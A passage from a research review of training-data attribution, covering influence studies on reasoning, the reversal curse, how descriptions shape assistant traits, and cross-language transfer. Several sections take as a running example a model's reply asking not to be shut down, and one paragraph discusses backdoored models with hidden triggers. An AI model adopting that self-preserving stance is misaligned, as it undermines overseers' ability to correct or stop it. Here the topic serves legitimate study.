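- **Reasoning (40).** Both models calculated the slope between two points in 20 questions. In the other 20, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91.
- **Control (20).** These resemble the other questions but contain their own answers, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?"

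The reasoning questions and their controls both include the instruction "Think step-by-step". The scores cover the whole answer, including the steps. Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the answer's information content (its negative log-probability) to make answers of different lengths comparable.

### Correlating the scores of two questions

Each question produces a list of 5 million scores. For every pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two lists.

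Suppose the first question needs the step 8 − 2 = 6 and the second needs 9 − 5 = 4. The table gives invented scores for a model that learned the method and for one that recalls individual steps.

| Document | Method: question 1 | Method: question 2 | Recall: question 1 | Recall: question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson on the slope formula | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Program that computes slopes | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
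| Page containing "8 − 2 = 6" | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Page containing "9 − 5 = 4" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The correlation is 0.9 for the first model and −0.78 for the second. If the sample included millions of unrelated documents, the second correlation would be close to zero.

However, a shared template could also produce a high correlation. If both answers contain "Substituting the values into the formula", a physics worksheet with the same line could score highly for both, even though it has nothing to do with slopes.

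In the smaller model, the slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32 with each other, but only 0.05 with the control question about the slope of −22. Factual questions had average correlations of 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one. For each type of reasoning question, Ruis and colleagues also took the highest correlation with any question that needed no reasoning, and counted how many pairs of questions within the type had a higher one.

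| Question type | Model | Pairs above that level, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 |

They concluded that superficial similarities mainly explain the correlations for linear equations. That leaves correlations for two kinds of reasoning in the smaller model and one in the larger.

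### What the controls leave open

The controls are good evidence against some simple explanations. The model's answer to the control question about the slope of −22 even mentions the change in y-coordinates divided by the change in x-coordinates, so it shares the topic and some of the method's wording with the real slope answers.

The shared instruction can't explain much of the correlation either, since the controls contain it too. It was still worth checking, because a model can learn when to reason from an arbitrary phrase, whatever it has learned about how to reason. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in part of a model's training data, and "Think duck duck goose" became about as effective at producing reasoning as "Think step by step".

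The controls don't match the layout of the worked answers, though. One pair of slope answers from the larger model was identical except for the numbers and had a correlation of 0.89. A pair from the smaller model had the same final answer, −22, but one had fewer line breaks, and the correlation was 0.55. Two similarly worded control questions, about children on a bus and marbles in a jar, had a correlation of 0.38 even though they involved no reasoning. Ruis and colleagues accept that formatting causes part of the correlation and say it was generally highest when the procedure and the formatting both matched.

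The influence formula shows why the two are hard to separate. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two answers. If the documents' gradients vary in roughly the way the Hessian $H$ describes, as theory predicts for a model whose predictions match its training data, then

$$\text{correlation}\approx\frac{g_1^\top H^{-1}g_2}{\sqrt{(g_1^\top H^{-1}g_1)(g_2^\top H^{-1}g_2)}}$$

The right-hand side measures how much training on one answer would help the model produce the other, and it contains no documents. A layout shared by the two answers helps, just as a shared method does.

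Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, varied the task and the answer format separately. They put five benchmarks, including maths problems and code, into seven formats such as true/false, multiple choice and JSON (a structured data format). Across eight models, the noise-corrected similarity between gradients was about 0.4 for different tasks in the same format and about zero for the same task in different classes of format.

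This makes the layout explanation more plausible, but it doesn't refute Ruis and colleagues. The gradients were computed only from the answers, and a letter or "True" contains no worked steps, so the gradients could share little procedure. Kim and colleagues also note that earlier evidence for abstract influence concerned pretraining documents, whereas they compared fine-tuning examples.

A better control would use the same template with a different method, such as dividing the change in x by the change in y. Another would reword the answer without changing the method. Researchers could also apply this measurement to traits, by correlating the scores of several differently worded replies about shutdown and comparing them with those for polite refusals on other subjects.

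### What ranked at the top

Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 documents for each question for answers, using keywords and Command R+, a Cohere model larger than the two they studied, and then checked the matches by hand. They found answers to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger, whose questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, they found a full answer only twice for the smaller model, each time with the steps in separate documents, and never for the larger.

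One objection is that the sample might not have contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the sample and found individual steps outside the top 500 documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. For one question they found every step, in documents ranked 896,542 and 4,997,351. This is a good reply to the objection for arithmetic, but for slopes and linear equations they found only three such steps. Few web pages calculate the slope between (93, 28) and (74, 47), so we can infer little from the answer's absence from the top 500.

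Documents that explain the method ranked highly. Code or equations for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. A worksheet on the order of operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. By comparison, a trivia list that included Everest's height was in the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions.

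These documents share a procedure with the questions, but many probably share words too. One influential document is a multiple-choice question about the slope of a line "passing through the points", a phrase that also appears in the slope questions. Another is a JavaScript function with the comment "Calculate the slope". BM25 could probably have found both, and Ruis and colleagues report no comparison with it. The binary search with renamed variables that Grosse and colleagues used is better evidence on whether influence depends on shared words.

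Another weakness is the judgement of what a document contains. Command R+ labelled how each top document related to its question, and Ruis and colleagues had to drop the label "reasoning traces" because the model applied it to almost everything. For linear equations, the model chose labels for unsolved equations 13,434 times and the label for solving one mathematically 2,415 times. Many of the top documents for linear equations therefore seem to share notation with the questions but not the procedure.

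Sindlinger and colleagues object that Ruis and colleagues did not isolate the property they studied or explicitly verify that the influential documents had it. Ruis and colleagues ran removal tests, but only on fine-tuning data. In one, they removed 2,000 of 8,000 reading-comprehension examples and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 0.38 when they removed the examples with the highest influence scores and 0.57 when they removed random ones. This supports the scoring method, but it can't show that the slope documents taught the model to calculate slopes during pretraining.

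### How concentrated the influence was

Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the answer's information content. This influence also varied less from question to question, especially in the larger model. Results for the controls were closer to those for the factual questions, so the instruction to think step by step probably doesn't explain the difference. Ruis and colleagues interpret these findings to mean that the models rely on a broader, more general set of documents when reasoning.

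The relative distribution seems to show the opposite, since the top documents in the larger model held a slightly bigger share of the positive influence for reasoning than for facts. For questions the model answered correctly, scores near the top fell roughly as a power of rank, with average exponents of −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts. At those rates, the first document scores about nine times as high as the 500th for reasoning and about seven times as high for facts.

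Noise may explain some of this difference. For the slope question with the steepest decline, the top document was a page about a 1946 lunar eclipse. Ruis and colleagues also suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over more documents.

The sample of 2.5 billion tokens could also have missed the most important documents. If reasoning depends on a few rare texts, the sample might contain none of them, and influence would look weak and diffuse. Ruis and colleagues reply that the top documents are clearly relevant, that the correlations are strong and mostly absent for the controls, and that a model is unlikely to need rare texts to subtract and multiply small numbers. The last point is persuasive for arithmetic, but harder reasoning may work differently. Ruis and colleagues present their results as evidence, not proof, and leave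 other kinds of reasoning to future work.

### Code and worked mathematics

For the smaller model, pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that includes programming and mathematics, were 50 times as common among the top 50 documents for reasoning questions as in the training data. For the larger model, they were 62 times as common. A source called "Math & Trivia" was over-represented by factors of 24 for the smaller model and 21 for the larger. Further down the ranking, other code was about twice as common as expected.

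Code and StackExchange were also over-represented for the reasoning controls, and among the documents that most reduced the probability of the reasoning answers. These sources therefore affect such answers strongly in both directions, even when no calculation is needed, so the results don't establish that code teaches models to reason.

Later studies suggest that code does help, though perhaps indirectly. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, scored fine-tuning examples for their influence and found that code had some positive influence on maths answers, and maths on code answers. The most influential words in maths solutions were logical connectives, while in code they were markers of syntax. After the team changed the training mix to include harder maths and easier code, accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 10 to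 20 percent, though this was an increase of only three problems, from three to six.

In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), Cook, Sapora and colleagues, including Ruis, tested whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure from its source code alone. The model could do this only if it also learned from other programs how code relates to its execution, either before or after it saw the new code. With that training, one piece of code could replace up to 100 worked examples, although the model followed the procedure less reliably than when the code was in its prompt. This is clearer evidence of abstract influence than the scans provide, because the training text described the procedure without demonstrating it on any particular input.

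### Worked examples in the same format

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and four kinds of arithmetic text. The models had to add and then multiply, but the arithmetic text contained only single operations and problems that multiplied first. The researchers then continued training a partly trained model with 152 million parameters, removing one kind of text at a time.

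| Text removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples in the test's format | 0 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Calculations written as code | 139 |
| Calculations described in words | 144 |

Code and verbal descriptions of the same kinds of calculation couldn't replace the worked examples. The model may have failed to transfer the procedure between formats, or it may have learned the procedure but not how to write the answer. Testing it in the verbal format too would help distinguish these explanations. Pretraining on code did help in a separate experiment with 86-million-parameter models. After the same amount of maths training, a model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, while one pretrained on web text solved 26.

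Lee and colleagues also found that rankings of individual passages did not carry over to runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers (correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09), although the kinds of text that mattered most did.

This may help explain why the scores from Ruis and colleagues' two models had an average correlation of only 0.02 for the same questions. They connect the low correlation to the idea that larger models rely on more abstract material. But the correlation was only 0.19 even for the capital of Belgium, a simple fact that both models stated in identical words. Differences between training runs or noise in the scores could be responsible instead. The finding that worked solutions and explanations of a method rank highly is therefore more trustworthy than any particular list of documents.

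## Word order and the reversal curse

Invented facts test shared words against shared meaning more cleanly than arithmetic does, because a researcher can write a training sentence, change one property and score each version. Grosse and colleagues did this after noticing a pattern in the results for the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington". The raw rankings included irrelevant passages, but the relevant ones consistently had a phrase like "first President of the United States" before Washington's name. For the larger models, the wording of the phrase varied a lot, but it still came before the name.

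### Invented presidents and substances

One invented fact was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". The other, about a made-up substance, was "Gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium". Only the end of each sentence ("Zorald Pfaff" and "hydrogenium and oxium") counted as the completion. The model couldn't have learned either fact beforehand, but real facts gave similar results.

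| Change to the Astrobia sentence | Influence |
|---|---|
| Reword it, keeping the meaning and leaving the name after the rest | Stays high |
| Remove the name | Falls to near zero |
| Change the meaning | Falls |
| Replace it with an irrelevant sentence | Near zero |
| Put the name first | Falls a lot |
| Put the name first and remove the presidency | About the same as with only the name moved |

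The last two rows are surprising. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" keeps some influence, but no more than a sentence that includes the name and leaves out the presidency. Its remaining influence seems to come from making the name more likely in general. The Gleem sentences showed the same pattern.

Neither word matching nor shared meaning can explain this. BM25 ignores word order, so it gives a sentence and its reversal the same score, and both sentences state the same fact. The influence also persisted after rewording, which is hard to explain if the model only learned a fixed phrase.

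The results fit a one-way association from the meaning of the earlier text to the particular words that follow. The rewordings varied only the first half of this association, because every version that kept its influence contained the exact name. They show that the model can recognise a context by its meaning, but they do not show that it can learn an answer from differently worded answers. Names are poorly suited to testing this because they have no paraphrases. A researcher could instead use a reply about shutdown, and score the influence of a passage in which a machine facing shutdown says "please leave me running" rather than "I would prefer to continue existing".

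### Translation in the wrong direction

Grosse and colleagues found the same effect for a query consisting of an English text and its Mandarin translation. In most of the 100 most influential passages, English came before Mandarin. In one example for the 52-billion-parameter model, a passage of five English sentences, each followed by its translation, had an influence of 0.116. Swapping the order within each pair reduced the influence to 0.030, and a passage containing only the Mandarin had an influence of 0.020. The English therefore added about 0.096 when it came before its translation and 0.010 when it came after. Grosse and colleagues say the reduction across such passages is at least tenfold, though in this example the total influence fell about fourfold.

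The swapped passage still alternated between the languages, so four of its five Mandarin sentences followed an English one, though not the one they translated. If the influence came from a general habit of writing Mandarin after English, most of it should have survived the swap. The influence seems to have depended on both meaning and order, with each Mandarin sentence translating the English one just before it.

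### Why order affects the score

The way gradient scores are calculated partly explains this, because a pair of positions adds most to the score when the same next token follows similar text. A simplified score treats "Zorald" and "Pfaff" as one token each and adds 1 for every pair with the same next token and similar preceding text.

| Training sentence | "Zorald" after a mention of Astrobia's presidency | "Pfaff" after "Zorald" | Total |
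|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, then name | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Name, then presidency | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Name without the presidency | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Presidency without the name | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the reversed sentence, the name comes before the words about Astrobia, so the relevant context no longer precedes the relevant next token. This count reproduces the main pattern in the experiment, including the match between the reversed sentence and the name alone.

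Grosse and colleagues suggest a more specific mechanism, in which a model builds up its representation of the preceding text starting in the lower layers, and works out the details of the next token in the upper layers. When it reads "George Washington was the first President", the lower layers represent Washington and the upper layers predict the presidency. To answer the query, the lower layers must represent the presidency and the upper layers must predict Washington's name. Unless the layers share weights, a change to how the lower layers represent Washington doesn't directly change how the upper layers predict his name.

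They also warn that influence scores might miss larger changes during training, through which a model could still learn to generalise across word orders. Testing this requires training a model and asking it questions.

### Models that cannot answer in reverse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on invented facts about celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 facts, and always after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so the models could learn that such sentences are reversible. The table shows how often the 175-billion-parameter model answered new prompts correctly.

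| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model can learn something without learning enough to produce the right answer, so they also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the fine-tuning data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 runs across four model sizes. In 11 of the runs, the correct name was slightly less likely on average. The runs shared the same facts, so this pattern may be due to the particular names, but the results don't suggest a small benefit that the tests were too weak to detect.

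Comparing the correct name with a random one has the same purpose as removing the presidency from the reversed Astrobia sentence. Fine-tuning makes every name in the data more likely, and the comparison shows whether the description makes the correct name more likely still.

The models could reverse a fact that was in their prompt. With three examples of the task, nearly all of them did so for every fact. Their failure therefore wasn't caused by an inability to infer "B is A" from "A is B".

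The evidence from real facts is weaker. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given a parent it had named, it named the child only 33 percent of the time. Berglund and colleagues didn't know what the training data contained, and they point out that GPT-4 may have learned to avoid revealing information about private individuals. Still, Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

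The influence scores and the fine-tuning experiments measure different things. The influence scores are approximate and describe small changes to a finished pretrained model. The fine-tuning experiments show what models failed to do after many training steps, but they used small artificial datasets and no pretraining. Both point in the same direction, so the influence result is unlikely to be only an error in the approximation. Neither shows that a model can't learn to reverse facts over a whole pretraining run.

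### Do separate layers cause the problem?

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed a model so simple that it has no early or late layers. It reads one token $x$ and gives each possible next token $y$ the score

$$\ell(y\mid x)=x^\top\Theta\,y$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the tokens' vectors and $\Theta$ is a matrix of weights. If each token's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the score for "B after A" is one entry of the matrix, and the score for "A after B" is its mirror image across the diagonal. Training on "A B" can raise the first entry without raising the second.

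Zhu and colleagues proved that the loss on the training data can become arbitrarily small while the loss on the reversed pair stays high, even if the model is trained on many other pairs in both orders. The same asymmetry between the model's input and what it predicts is therefore enough to cause the reversal curse, even without separate layers.

Separate layers could still make the problem worse in deep models. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained transformers with a single symbol for each entity. These models learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one order, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 at depths from 1 to 18 layers. When Wang and Sun instead gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and surname, with each token shared by ten entities, accuracy fell to 0.0 percent. Changing the depth didn't help, and neither did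 using the same embeddings for reading and predicting tokens.

Wang and Sun think that the models fail to connect an entity they read with the same entity when they predict it. To test this, they built a model that predicts an internal representation of the next entity instead of its name. The same lower layers produce an entity's representation whether the model is reading or predicting it. This model learned to reverse facts, which supports the idea behind Grosse and colleagues' mechanism. But it did worse when it was deeper or when more entities shared parts of their names. They attribute this to a second problem, that updating one entity's representation also disturbs those of entities with similar names.

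The success of Wang and Sun's one-layer transformers seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' theory. The likely reason is that the simple model in the theory has fixed token vectors, while Wang and Sun's models could learn theirs. The theory explains why a gradient step on one direction need not help the other, but it doesn't show that a model can never learn to reverse.

### Remedies

Most remedies train the model on the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, forwards and backwards, while keeping chosen strings such as names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. In a controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders made accuracy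 nearly identical in the two directions. It attributes the curse to left-to-right training rather than a failure to understand inverse relations.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same celebrity facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model nearly always chose the right name for a description. After ordinary fine-tuning, it almost never did, because it always chose names that had come last in the training sentences. They then had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the data, and added these to the fine-tuning set. After fine-tuning on this larger set, Gemini did about as well as it had with the facts in the prompt.

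Lampinen and colleagues also found an exception when they fine-tuned a model on an artificial body of knowledge with 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects but with nonsense names. The model did better than chance on reversed relations even without the added inferences. Related facts may have helped. If a model has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings", the wings can help it conclude that eagles are birds. Pretraining data contain many such connections, so pretrained models may handle reversals better than tests on isolated facts suggest.

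In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added seemingly uninformative sentences, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data instead of reversed facts. A 1-billion-parameter model then correctly answered up to 50 percent of reversed questions. They also proved that such sentences can produce reversal in a one-layer transformer, under simplifying assumptions about how it represents opposite relations. However, some of the added sentences are more informative than they seem. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" is close to the reversed fact, with "Alice's husband" in place of his name.

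Another approach is to train models that don't predict only from left to right. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80 percent on a task where Llama scored 0. Masked diffusion models also learn to fill in hidden tokens. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) contrasts them with left-to-right models, in which a sentence of the form "A is B" never directly trains the prediction of A from B.

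Seeing text on both sides isn't enough by itself to prevent the reversal curse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained a fill-in-the-blank model on the celebrity facts, and it answered 86.4 percent of reversed questions. Accuracy fell to 0 when they never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for, so that the model never had to predict it. The model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and simple linear tests found no consistent relation between them. This suggests that the model stored two separate associations, although the tests could have missed a more complex relation.

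A model that answers in both directions may therefore have learned each direction separately. If so, an attribution method would be correct to give different top passages for the two questions.

### Newer models

By 2026, the gap was much smaller for ordinary facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if a model could complete it in its original context. When GPT-5 answered without reasoning first, it recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts if the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74 percent if the question reversed it. With reasoning, the gap shrank from about 9 points to 2.

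Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. This is a close behavioural parallel to the Astrobia experiment, since direction mattered but phrasing didn't. However, many of these facts probably appear on the web in both orders, so the small gap doesn't show that newer models learn the reverse of a fact from seeing it in only one order.

Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder than direct ones. They conclude that the models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. A simpler explanation is that a multiple-choice question supplies the candidate names, so the model can start from each name and check whether the description fits, which is the direction it learned. Reasoning could help in the same way if the model generates possible names and checks them.

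### Descriptions of an assistant

Training data can teach a trait through examples or descriptions of behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions alone. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", without showing it any of Pangolin's replies. Then they asked it to answer as each chatbot.

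Repeating one sentence per chatbot 300 times had no clear effect. With 300 paraphrases instead, the largest model performed the right task 17 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent before fine-tuning. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so it shared no keywords with the description of the task. The best model scored 9 percent, which is evidence, though weak, of abstract influence from a description.

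A small effect of this kind can grow in later training. The same team trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to write film reviews, rewarding positive reviews a little and reviews in German much more. A model first fine-tuned on the chatbot descriptions wrote in German 88 percent of the time within 500 steps. A model that hadn't seen the descriptions of Pangolin never learned to earn the larger reward. Descriptions in pretraining data could similarly make a trait easier to reinforce in post-training, even if the pretrained model rarely shows it.

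These experiments don't isolate the effect of order, because the paraphrases included sentences such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", which put the behaviour before the name. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) did vary the order in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a model on definitions linking a made-up alias, such as "xyz", to a famous person, such as Cleopatra, and then asked whom the alias referred to. The model did very poorly whenever the alias came after the person in the definition.

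The third experiment in *The Reversal Curse* comes closest to testing a trait. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models on instructions for answering particular questions. Some instructions had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and others "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". Both forms require the same behaviour, but models trained on the first answered over 80 percent of the test questions correctly, while those trained on the second answered fewer than 7 percent correctly.

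If traits work the same way, "An assistant facing shutdown asks to stay on" should teach the behaviour better than "Asking to stay on is typical of an assistant facing shutdown". A low influence score for the second sentence could therefore be accurate, even though it means nearly the same thing as the first.

Stories have less of this problem because they usually present a situation before the response to it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on stories in which helpful characters become harmful after someone insults them, and the assistant then did the same in conversation. The insult came before the harmful behavior in both the stories and the chat.

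Larger experiments also suggest that descriptions matter, but they reveal less about order because their large, varied datasets probably contain many statements in both orders. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) generated about a billion tokens of documents depicting AI systems in situations like those in its tests. According to the summary in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), these documents made models more aligned or more misaligned, depending on which they described, and the effect persisted through post-training. *Social Priors* (2026) found that descriptions of users alone changed how much models trusted and cooperated with them.

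Order also limits what we can learn by asking a model about its own behaviour. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) studied models with a hidden trigger phrase that makes them misbehave. Training teaches such a model to misbehave when it sees the trigger, but answering a question about what would make it misbehave requires going from the misbehaviour to the trigger. Even after training on reversed examples, models reliably named their triggers only in restricted cases. A model's failure to name a trigger for a trait is therefore poor evidence that the trait has no trigger.

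## Influence across languages

The rewordings in the Astrobia experiment left the completion unchanged, but translation changes it too. A Korean version of the shutdown reply shares almost no tokens with an English story about a spaceship's computer, so if the story still makes the Korean reply more likely, shared wording can't be the reason.

Grosse and colleagues ran this test on the shutdown reply and on a simple factual completion about water. For each of their four models, they took the ten English passages that most influenced the English query and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of it. The passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the 810-million-parameter model, but their influence increased gradually with model size.

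This is some of the best evidence that larger models learn from more than wording, but the test covered only two queries and twenty passages per model. The published result is a chart of shaded cells, so we can't tell what fraction of the influence remained after translation in the largest model.

The choice of passages also makes the rise hard to interpret. The small model's top ten passages for the shutdown reply shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing", and translating the query removes this overlap. We should therefore expect those passages to have near-zero influence after translation, even if a passage about a pleading machine would have kept some influence in the same model. The water query is more informative, because the small model's top passages for simple facts often contained the relevant information, yet their influence also vanished.

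The translated shutdown prompts also kept the English labels "Human:" and "Assistant:". The score covers only the completion, but the labels affect the model's internal vectors at every later position and might help the model recognise a conversation with an AI system. The labels were the same at every model size, so they could explain the rise only if larger models made more use of them.

### Sharing between languages in fine-tuning

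Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *How do languages influence each other?*, studied more languages, but in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual model, on three classification tasks, with 2,000 examples in each of five languages per task. They scored the examples with TracIn, which sums gradient products from several points during training, and examined the 100 most influential examples for each test item.

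Test items usually depended most on examples in their own language, but many of the 100 most influential examples were in other languages. Even when the researchers doubled the data for the test language, more than half of the top 100 came from the other four languages in every case except Korean. A ranking that ignored language would have drawn two-thirds from those four, since the doubled language made up 4,000 of the 12,000 examples.

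Two of the tasks used the same content in all five languages. When the task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another, about 60 percent of the influential examples from other languages were translations of influential examples in the test language. For judging paraphrases, the share was between 31 and 46 percent. Translated text can make languages look more alike than they are. The model's reliance on the test language was roughly 10 percentage points higher for product reviews that users had written in their own languages.

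Choenni and colleagues found that the model's reliance on other languages grew after the second pass through the data. But which examples it relied on depended heavily on what else was in the training set. When they left Korean out and trained again, only 5 percent of the top examples for Korean test items were translations of the Korean examples that had mattered before, and only 4 percent of the top examples from other languages reappeared. Some of this change may be ordinary variation between training runs.

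Classification makes sharing between languages easy, which is a bigger limitation for our purposes. A Spanish pair and a French pair that are both paraphrases have the same correct label, so their output errors are similar whatever the model has learned about the two languages. In text generation, a Korean reply and an English story have different next tokens at nearly every position. Choenni and colleagues also suspect that models would share less between languages when generating text.

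### What survives translation

Korean was the most isolated language in the paraphrase task, supplying about 13 percent of the top examples on average. Only about 11 percent of those were entirely in Hangul, the Korean alphabet, and the rest mixed scripts. For instance, one Korean sentence in the dataset lists the members of a family in Latin letters, from "Danilo Jr." to "Christina". A method that mostly matched names could find examples like these in any language.

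Digits and program code cause the same problem, because they look alike in English and Korean text. Loanwords are a problem mainly between languages with the same alphabet. Turkish "hidrojen" may share tokens with English "hydrogen", while the Korean word shares none. Korean therefore provides a stricter test than Turkish, the other language Grosse and colleagues used. Their Korean shutdown completion has no names, digits, code or Latin letters, so apart from the labels in the prompt, it could share little more than spaces and punctuation with an English passage.

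Bilingual documents are harder to rule out. If a supposedly English passage includes some Korean, it shares tokens with the query, and a researcher can check for this by reading the passage. But bilingual documents can also matter without appearing in the list. The model may have learned from them which Korean words correspond to which English ones, and an English passage could then influence a Korean reply through that correspondence. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) uses data attribution during pretraining to study a related question. Its hypothesis is that parallel text and occurrences of the target word encourage a model to translate a word instead of copying it.

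The translation test is also limited because a model can match individual words and phrases across languages. Suppose a model has learned that "continue existing" and its Korean equivalent mean the same thing. A passage about stock market colleges that want to "continue existing" could then raise the probability of the Korean reply, although the passage has nothing to do with machines or survival. This influence would come from the meaning of a phrase, and it wouldn't show that the model had learned what a character facing death is like.

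The largest model's top ten passages for the shutdown reply could help distinguish these possibilities. They include the commentary on jihadism, which shares a phrase with the reply and little else, and the spaceship scene, which shares its theme. If both kept their influence in Korean, the model could be translating phrases. If only the spaceship scene did, that would be much better evidence for the character account. Grosse and colleagues don't discuss which of the ten passages kept their influence.

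### Facts learned in another language

For factual questions, researchers can count how often the answer appears in each language's training data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, did this for 1,197 facts in 12 languages, using saved versions of OLMo-7B, a model trained mostly on English. They counted the documents in which a fact's two names appeared together, and this count explained most of the results. In the final version they studied, the logarithm of the count had a correlation of 0.93 with the chance of a correct answer.

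However, the model also answered some questions correctly in languages where the fact was rare, including 238 in Korean. Liu and colleagues attributed these mainly to transfer from English, and found that most of it happened early in training. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model answered over 60 percent of these questions correctly within the first 20,000 of 400,000 training steps. Languages written in the Latin alphabet kept improving for longer. The alphabet seemed to matter more than the language family, since Turkish kept improving while Greek, which is more closely related to English, levelled off early.

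Some of these answers may not have come from English. Liu and colleagues counted a fact as rare if it fell below a document cutoff, which they chose separately for each language to predict correct answers as well as possible. The cutoff for Arabic was 3,485 documents, so a fact could appear in thousands of documents and still count as rare. Many of the surprising answers were also about continents or religions, where there are few possible answers and a model can often guess correctly.

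Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, dealt with both problems. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on Persian text from which they had removed information about 500 facts. Persian and English use different scripts and share almost no vocabulary. The researchers then asked the model to choose between the correct answer and four similar ones. For an Iranian's birthplace, for example, the alternatives were other Iranian cities. The table shows how often each model chose correctly in Persian, depending on whether it got the same fact right in English.

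| Persian training text | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 39.9% | 24.4% |

The bottom row is the cleanest test. Knowing a fact in English raised accuracy in Persian from about 24 to 40 percent, even though the model had never seen the subject's name in its Persian training text. If we treat 24.4 percent as the rate for guessing, roughly one in five of the facts it got right in English had transferred. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made almost no difference to accuracy in Persian, so the loss of data doesn't explain why accuracy was lower than after training on the complete text.

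Shallow cues can make transfer look stronger. When the wrong answers were random instead of similar, accuracy rose from 39.9 to 49.9 percent. Transfer also depended on how often the English data mentioned a subject. Accuracy was close to the guessing level for subjects mentioned fewer than 1,000 times and reached 46 to 51 percent for those mentioned between 100,000 and 10 million times.

These results make it more plausible that English text can affect answers in an unrelated language, but they also suggest the effect is small for individual facts. A theme such as the wish to survive appears in far more texts than a fact such as a person's birthplace. If frequency matters for themes as it does for facts, the theme should transfer better. None of these studies tests this, and results from a 572-million-parameter model may not hold for large models.

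### Shared concepts inside models

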